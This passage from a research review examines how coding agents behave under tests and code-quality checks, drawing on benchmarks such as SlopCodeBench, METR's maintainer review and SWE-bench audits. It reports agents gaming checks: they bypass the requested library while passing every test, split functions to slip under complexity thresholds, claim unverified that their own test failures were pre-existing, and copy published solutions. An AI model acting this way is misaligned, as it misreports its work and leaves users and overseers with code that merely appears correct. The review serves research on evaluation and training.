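They do not consider the behaviour reward hacking. The tests were accurate, the agents couldn't read the tests' code, and a proper library would have passed all of them. The agents met every condition the check covered but left out part of what the user asked for.

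### Smaller losses, and the run that ignored the tests

Even the Claude runs whose demos used the library left out some of the surrounding work. All three Claude runs without browser tests included a package manifest, the file that lets other developers install an Angular library, and 10 or 11 files of unit tests, but none of the six with browser tests included either. Strict type checking, a compiler setting that catches more mistakes, was on in all three runs without browser tests and only one of the six with them.

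The manifest figures partly reflect a different choice of tools. Without browser tests, Claude always set up its project with Angular's standard tool, which can create library packages, but it used that tool only once when it had the tests. The agent therefore did not necessarily decide six separate times to leave out a manifest, although it may have changed tools in response to the tests.

GPT also wrote no unit tests in any of its six runs with browser tests available. In one of those runs, it never started the browser tests. It asked for the tool's help text once, built a library with all four parts, reviewed the code and stopped after about nine minutes. The researchers wrote a page to display the library and found that it passed 161 tests, about as many as the libraries from runs without access to the browser tests.

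Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that using the tests, rather than merely having them, leads agents to bypass the library. The support is weak, because the agent delivered no demo page in this run and so had no other place to put the code. It also wrote no unit tests. In the other runs, the lack of unit tests fits the explanation that agents replaced them with browser tests, but that can't explain this run, because the agent never ran any browser tests.

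Claude's demo used every part of the library in four of the six runs with tests, including all three with the caution. GPT bypassed at least one part in all five runs in which it ran the tests, with or without the caution. These are differences between products, not just models, because Copilot also gives each model its own default instructions and tools.

### When an end-to-end test becomes cheap

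In the opening budget, end-to-end tests were among the least practical checks for laboratories to run on every attempt. Here, agents could run them repeatedly because the tests were quick and the researchers had already built them. In one recorded run, all 222 finished in 52 seconds. Claude called the tests between 35 and 114 times per run. If every call had run the full set at that speed, testing would have taken between 30 and 99 minutes per run.

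Claude's runs also took longer with the browser tests, at 65 to 221 minutes compared with 17 to 27 minutes without them. Some of the improvement in the scores may therefore come from working longer, although an agent that can see which behaviours still fail has a better reason to continue.

An agent that can freely run an end-to-end test can thus start optimizing for it, just as it can with a unit test. The test improved the work it covered, raising scores from at most 189 to almost 222, but reuse and packaging got worse in many runs. Replacing a weak check with a stronger one changes which work is checked, but some of what the user wants will usually remain unchecked.

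The missing check was also easy to run, so the difficulty of running it can't explain why it was absent from the loop. The researchers' audit is a short program that reads the source code and counts the places where the demo calls the library. It doesn't need a browser. Most of the effort went into building it, because somebody had to realise that a demo might bypass the library, define what counts as using it, and record where each agent had put its files.

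### How much the comparison can support

The experiment covers one task and two agents, with only three runs for each combination of agent and instructions, so the effect of the caution is especially uncertain. Claude bypassed part of the library in two of the three runs without the caution and none of the three with it. If the caution made no difference, chance alone would put both of those runs in the group without it one time in five.

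The instructions also differed in several ways at once. Agents with browser tests also received the original table's demonstration pages. The version without the caution omitted some advice about structuring Angular code, including a reminder to use services or similar constructs to hold information that changes, which is close to what the audit looked for. The task description still asked for this in every run, but the shorter instructions may have made it less prominent.

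The demo page is a larger problem. Agents without browser tests delivered no page that the tests could drive, so the researchers wrote one and connected it to each library. An agent can't bypass its library in a page that somebody else writes. One of these Claude libraries had no keyboard navigation code, and the researchers' page supplied what was needed. The audit did not count the navigation code as missing, though it probably would have under the rule for the other runs.

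The experiment shows that agents can get full marks while bypassing the library, but it is uncertain how much the tests contribute to this behaviour, because having a demo page to fill may also contribute. A fourth set of instructions that asked for the page but withheld the tests would help separate the two effects.

The scores for runs without browser tests are more reliable. The researchers corrected an error in one of their own pages, which lowered that run's score from 170 to 148, and they estimate that any remaining errors affect at most eight behaviours per run. The gap between the best run without browser tests and the worst run with them is 32.

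### Which checks agents choose for themselves

In the Microsoft experiment, the researchers decided whether browser tests were available. Usually, though, an agent can run several checks and has to choose among them. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) recorded these choices while six models built a small task-management service. The service had 25 web addresses for creating and changing tasks, projects and comments, and kept its data in memory, so the agents needed no database.

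Each model made 15 attempts. Canedo counted how often the agent ran the compiler and whether it ever ran a demo script that exercised the whole program.

| Model | Compiler runs per attempt | Share of compiler runs that succeeded | Attempts with at least one demo run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 53% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 61% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 13% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.7 | 17% | 40% |
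| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.7 | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 | 10% | 0% |

Every model used the compiler, but how often they ran the demo ranged from always to never. The time and effort needed to run it are unlikely to explain this difference, because all the models had the same tool for running commands, and a demo of a small program that keeps its data in memory should finish quickly.

The state of the program may better explain how often an agent runs the full demo, since an agent still correcting compiler errors has less reason to try it. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash imply that only about one in five of its compile attempts succeeded. The paper also does not reproduce the agents' prompt, so the rates may partly measure how well each model followed any instruction to run the demo.

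Canedo proposes the demo rate as an indicator of a model's ability, but it matches the paper's own quality scores only loosely. An AI judge gave GPT-5 a higher average score than Claude Haiku 4.5, although Haiku ran the demo more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran it and still scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Newer models check their finished work almost every time. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 89 command-line tasks. The harness did not tell the models to test their work, but they checked their first complete solution in 99.5 per cent of cases.

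Zhang and colleagues found a much lower rate, but this is compatible with the higher one because they counted checks per editing turn, and an agent can make ten edits before testing the result once. Luo and colleagues also define a check broadly, counting both listing a directory to confirm that a file exists and running a full set of tests.

### What a passing check is worth when the agent wrote it

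To find out whether these checks worked, Luo and colleagues repeated each agent's commands in a fresh environment, stopped at the first complete solution and ran the benchmark's official test on it. They could then compare the result of the agent's own first check with the official result.

When a check revealed an error, the solution was wrong 93 per cent of the time. But the checks exposed only 61 per cent of the wrong solutions, and when a check revealed no error, the solution was correct only 52 per cent of the time. Agents repaired about half of the errors their checks exposed. Checking was still worthwhile, since the work after the first solution raised the average success rate from 32 to 57 per cent.

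The strongest models didn't expose the largest share of their errors. GPT-5.5's checks revealed 50 per cent of its wrong first solutions, compared with 70 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. GPT-5.5 probably had fewer obvious errors left to find, as 49 per cent of its first solutions were already correct, against 12 per cent for the smaller model. GPT-5.5 also fixed 75 per cent of the errors its checks exposed, while Qwen3.5-9B fixed 24 per cent.

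For larger programming tasks, a passing result on an agent's own test can be almost useless for predicting whether its work is correct. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 73 features to build in successive stages and never showed them the results of the hidden tests. In 74 per cent of the stages, the last test the agent ran passed. Of those stages, 52.7 per cent passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4 per cent of all stages. Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall, but its work passed the hidden tests about 68 per cent of the time whether its own last test had passed or failed.

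A common reason is that the agent makes the same mistake in both the code and the test. Suppose the shop's specification says that the discount applies to goods but not to delivery. An agent that overlooks this will apply the discount to the whole bill and then write a test that expects 10 per cent off the whole bill, so the test will pass even though the code is wrong.

Wang and colleagues identified 239 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent's own tests had touched on every requirement and the last of them had passed. None came directly after a failed stage. Faulty logic or a misread specification accounted for 54 per cent of these failures, and a missed case or unfinished feature for another 24 per cent. The hidden tests were fair. In a sample of 60 such stages, the specifications stated the first expectation that failed in 34 and implied it in 12, and the agent could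 have worked it out from the existing code in the other 14.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in finite element analysis, a method for simulating physical systems such as a loaded beam. Some agents wrote programs that passed the agents' own checks but failed the independent evaluation.

Tests can also be too weak to fail. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined how strongly tests in agent-written pull requests checked the program's results. Depending on the agent, between 18 and 67 per cent of new test files contained what the researchers counted as a strong check. Such checks appeared in only 18.2 per cent of changes that added a feature, compared with 25.6 per cent of bug fixes. The researchers suggest that people get better tests by asking for them as a separate goal, but their data doesn't include the prompts, so it can't show that asking makes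 the difference.

Asking an agent for a particular kind of test doesn't guarantee a useful one either, because the agent can meet the request with a test that checks too little. A property-based test generates many inputs and checks that a rule holds for all of them. For the discount function, a useful rule is that the new total is always 90 per cent of the old one. An agent could instead write the rule that the new total is never negative. This would still be a property-based test with thousands of inputs, but it would pass even if the function added 10 per cent instead of subtracting it.

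In these studies, agents could usually run their checks as often as they wanted. When they can't, the limit can directly determine which checks their work gets. In one case from *PhysCodeGym* (2026), an agent reached its limit on launches of Blender, a 3D graphics program, and then revised its code once more. The agent could not run the revision, which passed checks that only read the code but produced output that failed the benchmark's checks.

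Agents also skip checks that would take very little effort. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 367 stages ended with the agent's own last test failing. In 321 of them, the agent declared that the failure had nothing to do with its work or had been there before it started. It could have checked that claim by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 cases.

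## Experiments in which agents extend the same code many times

Most of the agents in those experiments finished one piece of work, and the researchers then judged it. But people keep changing a program for years, so they also care how hard the next change will be. A maintainer who reads the code can predict this, but direct evidence comes only from making later changes and recording how often they fail and how much work they take.

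This makes ease of change one of the properties that take the most work to check. Somebody has to choose a plausible next change, write tests for it and have an agent attempt it. One attempt isn't enough, because the amount of work the agent does varies by chance. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) had an agent repeat the same task ten times on the same code, and the attempt that used the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest. Ten such attempts for each of the 409,600 rollouts in the illustrative training run would add about 4.1 million agent sessions, all of which would have to finish before the laboratory could calculate the rewards.

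### One program, three extensions

Suppose the online shop starts with a discount calculation on its website. Each of three later requests adds a new place to use discount codes and a new rule that applies to all codes. One agent copies the calculation into each new place, while another moves it into a shared function at the first request. The table shows how many places in the code each agent has to edit.

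| Request | Edits when copying | Edits when sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Accept codes in the phone app; codes now expire | 2 | 3 |
| Show discounts on invoices; delivery is now excluded | 3 | 2 |
| Accept codes for subscriptions; one code per order | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

Both programs pass their tests after every request. Copying takes less work for the first request, so anyone who judged the agents at that point would prefer it. Total work is equal after two requests, and copying has taken more after three. If the shop then changes only a rule, the copying agent has to edit four places, while the sharing agent has to edit one. The copying agent may also miss a place that no test covers.

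### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of growth. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. An agent writes a program for the first specification and extends its own code at each later checkpoint. Every checkpoint starts with a new conversation, so only the files carry over. The specifications describe what the program must do but not how to organise it, and the agent never sees the tests.

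One problem asks for a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic rewriting, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program will have to rewrite much of it to support the other languages.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every current and earlier test at 14.8 per cent of checkpoints. It passed every current test at 28.1 per cent. Core tests cover behaviour that the specification states or shows. Across all models, the pass rate on these tests fell from 64.6 to 35.5 per cent over the course of a problem, while the cost per checkpoint grew 2.2-fold. Worse code may have contributed to both changes, but so may harder requests and the growing amount of code to read.

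Orlanski and colleagues computed two measures of quality from the code itself. Erosion starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with each extra condition or loop. Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code).

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. On one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 and its complexity rose from 13 to 92, so its mass increased from about 80 to about 1,425. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for seven options.

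Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Over a run, duplication grew by 96 per cent, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed.

The researchers computed the same measures for 473 open-source Python repositories, using up to 30 commits, or saved changes, from each.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
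| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The difference in levels is large, and it holds for both little-known and popular repositories. The difference in speed is harder to interpret because an agent's step adds a whole set of new features to a young program, while a step for people is the interval between sampled commits, often in a large and mature project.

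The benchmark also can't show that tests caused the erosion. The agents had no visible test suite to optimize for, and their basic instructions were to satisfy the specification and do nothing more. The models may have learned to write this way from earlier training on test results, but the experiment did not vary their training.

Newer models write less repetitive code, but their erosion is not consistently lower. On *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's funders, GPT 6 Astra has the highest strict pass rate, at 16.3 per cent of checkpoints. Its verbosity is 0.158, about half of GPT 5.5's 0.319, but its erosion is higher, at 0.559 compared with 0.494. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 more computing, by raising its effort setting from medium to extra-high, reduced erosion from 0.700 to 0.495 and raised the cost per checkpoint from $0.99 to $4.17, while the strict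 pass rate fell from 14.3 to 12.8 per cent. The leaderboard gives averages for whole runs, so it doesn't show whether newer models' code deteriorates more slowly.

### Instructions compared with measurements

Asking for better code takes much less work than checking it. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models either a list of bad habits to avoid or an instruction to plan before coding. They say this improved the code's starting quality by up to a third, though their detailed results show reductions of up to 35 per cent in verbosity and 62 per cent in erosion. The code still deteriorated by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4 with the list of bad habits finished with better code than it started with. The instructions raised costs by 12 per cent on average, and the list lowered the strict pass rate by an average of 2.4 points.

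An instruction can improve how an agent writes each new piece of code, but it doesn't show how much mess has built up. An agent that follows it nine times out of ten still adds some duplication at every stage. Instructions are therefore a poor substitute for a check in long projects.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested such a check on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. After each turn that changed code, a program measured the changed functions and listed any with a complexity above 6. Agents in the comparison group received the same general advice at the same points, but no measurements. Other agents received the advice and a coverage report, which listed the changed lines that the agent's own tests did not run.

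| Model | Erosion with advice only | Effect of adding the complexity report | Effect of adding the coverage report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 | +0.067 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 | +0.056 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 | +0.014 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | +0.108 |

The complexity report kept erosion close to zero at every checkpoint. Repeated advice also reduced erosion, especially with Haiku, whose erosion was 0.383 lower than with no messages.

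The coverage report had the opposite effect, clearly increasing erosion in three of the four models. This fits the multitask model, although the only incentive here was a target in the report. Coverage also took longer to measure. Rerunning the agent's tests took 10 to 17 seconds per turn, equal to 33 to 44 per cent of the model's own working time, whereas the complexity report required only a quick analysis of the changed files.

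Near-zero erosion makes the code look better than it is. If an agent splits a function with a complexity of 16 into two functions with complexities of 9 and 8, both fall below the threshold of 10, although the program makes the same decisions as before. To estimate the effect of such splitting, Chapados and colleagues merged functions that had only one caller back into that caller. For three models, only 8 to 18 per cent of the difference in erosion remained. Total branching did fall by 14 to 21 per cent, so some of the simplification was real, but they found no detectable gain in correctness.

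### What messy code costs the next agent

If erosion makes code harder to change, it should lead to lower pass rates and higher costs at the next checkpoint. In SlopCodeBench, erosion's correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate was −0.018, practically zero, and its correlation with cost was 0.167. The number of lines in the program predicted both outcomes better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502.

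Trivedi and Schmitt tested the effect directly in May 2026. They built six pairs of repositories with the same behaviour but different numbers of warnings from SonarQube, a program that looks for poor code. AI agents created three of the pairs by adding duplication, dead code and other faults to a clean repository, and the other three by cleaning up a messy one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, 660 trials in total.

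The agents passed 91.3 per cent of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1 per cent on the messier code. On the cleaner code they used 7.1 per cent fewer input tokens and 8.5 per cent fewer output tokens, and they returned to files they had already edited 34 per cent less often. The reduction in input tokens came mainly from tasks involving several modules, where they used 10.7 per cent fewer. For tasks concentrated in one complicated region, they used 1.8 per cent more input tokens on the cleaner code, perhaps because the clean-up had spread the code over more functions.

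The token savings are small compared with the noise. On six control tasks, chosen so that cleanliness should make no difference, input tokens still differed by 3.8 per cent. On the other 27 tasks, the effect ranged from 47 per cent fewer tokens to 44 per cent more. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so they have an interest in showing that clean code saves money.

Code written by agents may cause more trouble than this artificially messy code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. An agent attempted each later change twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from its own earlier work. The study made 1,996 such comparisons across five agent systems and two models.

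Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than from the developers' code. When all earlier tests also had to pass, their success rate fell from 33.6 to 19.6 per cent. The losses occurred mainly where the inherited code already failed tests from earlier changes, which happened in 68 per cent of cases. In 619 comparisons where the inherited code passed those tests and had not already solved the new task, agents succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time from their own code and 54.3 per cent from the developers' code.

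The agents in this experiment couldn't see the earlier tests, so running those tests after every change, as a pass-to-pass check does, might prevent much of the harm that Pan and colleagues measured, without any special check of maintainability. But inherited code that passed its tests was not always safe to build on. One agent, asked to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, repaired only the lines that the task used, while the developers had repaired the whole module. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Code that the developers added later relied on the wider repair, and 8 of 10 tests failed when the agent made its third change. The typical change in these sequences was only 17 lines long, which may be too short to reveal many problems of this kind.

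Other benchmarks also make agents build on their earlier work. *SWE-CI* (2026) carries the effects of each modification into later rounds, and *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) requires every stage to preserve the behaviour from earlier ones. In a single sequence, however, a later failure may come from a harder request or from worse inherited code, two causes that Pan and colleagues' paired design separates.

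### When higher costs count as a failure

The only harm from an agent's messy code may be that later work costs more. This is still drift, but whether it is a failure depends partly on the cost of preventing it. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026), in *Everything but the Software*, measured both costs. In 315 runs, agents built a small Python package by adding ten features, then attempted a change that the researchers had withheld until then. In some runs, a separate session cleaned up the code after every feature. In others, an AI reviewer read the code and left notes for the next session.

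Cleaning up removed every function with a complexity above 10, but building the ten features cost 1.84 to 2.25 times as much with it, and the next change was not consistently cheaper. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the clean-up sessions added about 60 credits, while the final change cost about 11 credits in runs without them. Even if cleaning up made every later change free, it would take six changes to recover that cost. If it saved 7 per cent per change, roughly the token saving that Trivedi and Schmitt found, it would take about 78.

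This calculation leaves out people who have to read the code, and it assumes that the extra cost of messy code stays constant. If each change made the next one cost 5 per cent more, the cost of a change would double after about 14 changes. As costs rise, an agent can also run out of time or tokens and fail. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) found in 465 agent-written pull requests that a code health score can predict how many tokens an AI review uses. It also warns that a measure tuned to reduce token use could stop reflecting what human owners need.

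In Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin's experiment, only one of the 315 runs finished the ten features with a previously working behaviour broken. The system probably helped by undoing failed changes and stopping agents from editing accepted tests. However, the protected tests also obstructed new work. GPT 6.1 Sol often failed to add a ranking feature because an earlier test, which it had written itself, allowed only a fixed list of methods.

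Review looked more promising than clean-up for one model, Gemini 4 Argon, which completed the final change in 16 of 21 runs with reviews, 8 of 21 with clean-up and 6 of 21 with neither. Many of the failures were security faults that complexity measures can't detect, in which a supposedly read-only view of the data let users change it through newly added methods. The difference between review and clean-up could still be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the other two models showed no similar benefit.

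The AI review roughly doubled the cost of the work, so this experiment did include an expensive check at every step. But the reviewer judged the code by reading it and never tried to extend it. The clean-up sessions had targets for complexity, duplication and style warnings, which are easily measured proxies for maintainability, like the quality scores in SlopCodeBench and the SonarQube warnings.

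No agent in these experiments gets feedback after every step on how hard its code is to change in practice. Researchers could provide this feedback by trying several sample changes on a copy of the code and reporting the results to the agent. At GPT 5.5's average of $1.51 per checkpoint, three sample changes after each of the 196 checkpoints in SlopCodeBench would cost about $890, compared with $296 for the original run. Writing 588 realistic changes and their hidden tests would probably cost far more.

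## Re-examination of accepted work: reviewers, fuller tests and field data

Researchers can also take finished code that has passed a low-effort check, apply a more laborious one and count the failures. The count measures what the first check missed, but it doesn't show why the agent wrote faulty code. The agent may have learned to do so from training on weak tests, the task description may have been vague, or the agent may have lacked information that the project's developers had.

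### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the 12 open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review patches that agents had written for the benchmark's issues. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. The four saw each patch as an ordinary pull request, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it, and either accepted it or requested changes.

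The 296 patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR also resubmitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of those. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

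The models passed the tests on about 56 per cent of issues. Maintainers would have merged patches for about 21 per cent of issues, or about 31 per cent after the adjustment. By the adjusted figure, they would have rejected roughly half of the work that passed the tests. The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7.

The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 80 per cent. That range would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would exaggerate the gap.

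The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the issue or contained a bug, some broke other code, and others were of poor quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch many of the functional faults, but not most of the quality problems. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had functional faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

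Agents had one attempt at each issue, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore does not conclude that agents can't produce mergeable code, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the quality problems. An agent that hasn't been told a project's conventions may break them even if its training never encouraged it to. The review was also unusual because maintainers could not run the project's automated tests or style checks, and METR asked them not to penalize patches for lacking tests.

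If training on tests harms the properties that tests leave out, newer models might show a larger gap between pass rate and acceptance. METR's data are only weak evidence of this. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate (standard error 5.5), though slower improvement would not in itself be drift. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), and in scikit-learn the gap narrowed.

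METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about 50 minutes when its work is graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when it is graded by the maintainers. These estimates are less stable than the acceptance rates because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

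### Newer models

Models have since achieved near-perfect scores on this benchmark. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent in September 2026 and no longer adds new models.

Newer benchmarks include quality in the score. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) reported "tasteful solve rates", which require more than passing tests, on its Senior SWE-Bench. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7 per cent. Each solved 33 tasks to that standard, but they had only 13 in common. Cognition's FrontierCode uses criteria that maintainers wrote for deciding whether to merge a change. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3 per cent on the benchmark's main set of tasks.

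These scores suggest that current models still often fall short of a maintainer's standard. But the tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified, so subtracting 35 from 97 doesn't give the size of METR's gap today. Measuring today's gap would require maintainers to review newer models' patches for the original issues.

### Running the tests that the benchmark left out

Finding some of these faults requires no human judgement. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, written by three agent systems. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all the test files in each project, 68 patches (7.8 per cent) failed. One of these changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, apparently making the data incompatible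 with the function that decodes it. A test for decoding already existed, but in a file that the benchmark didn't run.

To find faults that the developers' tests did not cover, Wang, Pradel and Liu had a language model write tests that either the agent's patch or the developers' patch would pass, but not both. These tests showed that 29.6 per cent of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' patches. A patch can behave differently without being wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

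One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy was rejecting points for having imaginary coordinates when they had none, but only if a setting called "evaluate" was off. The developers corrected the way SymPy recognises imaginary numbers. The agent instead skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy would also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

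The researchers estimate that 11 per cent of all accepted patches are incorrect, counting only those that were certainly wrong. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31 per cent. Much of this uncertainty comes from vague issue descriptions, which make the correct behaviour hard to determine. Because generating tests was expensive, the researchers used a small model and covered at most ten functions per patch, so they may have missed some differences.

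Later studies found more errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, cite SWE-ABS, a study in which stronger tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. They also audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and found that 26.1 per cent of 1,854 passing patches were wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two AI models judged it incorrect and a runnable example showed that it broke existing behaviour.

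These percentages should not be averaged. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, audited 33 studies and declined to combine their error rates because the studies started with different sets of patches and used different rules for deciding what was wrong. For example, the rate of 29 per cent (22 of 77) covers patches that were already under suspicion rather than all accepted patches.

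A correct patch can also be poor evidence of an agent's skill. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When GitHub was blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

Tests designed to find security faults can miss them. *SecProbe* (2026) had agents repair security vulnerabilities and ran tests that tried to exploit the repaired code. Two judges also rated one patch for each of 353 tasks, and experts reviewed the 41 patches on which the ratings differed most. The experts judged 29 of these incomplete, including eight of the 100 patches that had passed the tests. More of those 100 could also be incomplete, because the experts saw only the disputed patches. The agents were asked to improve security, so these results do not show how often agents asked for ordinary features write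 code that works but is unsafe.

Another approach uses defects that took developers time to discover. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) selects changes with defects that developers later repaired. Each of 11 models attempts the original task, and its patch must pass the tests for both the original change and the repair. The repair's tests take little effort to run, but they exist only because somebody encountered and repaired the defect.

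### Tests that reject correct work

Closer examination can also show that a test rejects correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while experienced engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

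Many of the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. Tests that accepted incomplete work were less common. The agents' review found them in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark, and the engineers found them in 9.4 per cent. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. Its models compete on these tasks, so it has an interest in attributing failures to faulty tests.

Dan and colleagues, who mostly work for Scale AI, repaired or removed even more tasks, 480 of the 731. The main fault was in the grading software or environment in 247 cases, and in 141 the tests required something the instructions left out. Insufficient tests were the main fault in only 34. In one task, the instructions said to use a folder's name if no other name was available. Agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

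Twenty-three engineers spent a total of 404 hours on this work, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that AI-assisted audits had flagged. At the $50 per half-hour assumed in the opening budget, it would cost about $40,000, or $55 for each task in the original benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 per cent on the revised set of 642 tasks.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the problem was even more widespread in the SWE-Gym training tasks. When a test seemed to require something the task didn't specify, AI agents wrote a different fix that followed the description and ran the tests on it. In 55 per cent of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, a fix that an AI model considered reasonable failed at least one test. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 45 suspect requirements without knowing the verdicts. They agreed in 33 cases that neither the task description nor the repository settled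 what the test required.

These flaws were much more common in tasks that seemed hard. In a sample of the original tasks, tests rejected correct work in 74 per cent of those the starting model never solved and 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved. Laboratories often drop tasks that a model never solves, because this takes almost no effort. But dropping them removes few of the errors that affect training, because GRPO gets no training signal from a task that every rollout fails.

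A faulty test does more harm when it accepts some correct attempts and rejects others. In one task, the model had to add a warning that pandas, a data library, would stop supporting a certain kind of input, but the wording was not specified. All eight rollouts added a warning. The two that reproduced the developers' exact sentence passed, while four others failed only because their wording differed. Training therefore encouraged the model to reproduce the developers' published wording, which was not part of the task.

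### Training on the repaired tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets were similarly difficult. The scores are the percentage of new tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
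| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks raised scores by 2.4 points on Verified and 2.7 on Pro compared with training on the original tasks. The differences are modest, and the scores of individual runs overlapped on both benchmarks. The audited set also contained more hard tasks that the model could learn from, so removing misleading rewards may not explain the whole gain.

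In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, wrongly rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning. Delay alone doesn't explain the results here, because the model trained on the original tasks fell from 52.5 per cent at step 30 to 48.0 per cent by step 80 on a separate set of 100 tasks. The model trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0 per cent.

The extra tests made no detectable difference to the benchmark scores, but they do show whether wrong patches became more common during training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues applied them to passing patches from runs trained without the extra tests. On the 143 tasks that had extra tests, the share of these patches that failed them stayed at about 19 per cent throughout the 80 steps.

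This is evidence against drift in that run, although the extra tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches. The starting model already wrote many wrong patches that passed, so someone who re-examined only the finished model would have found a large gap and might have blamed the latest training. Earlier training, including any on test results, could still have contributed to that gap.

### Tests that agents write in real projects

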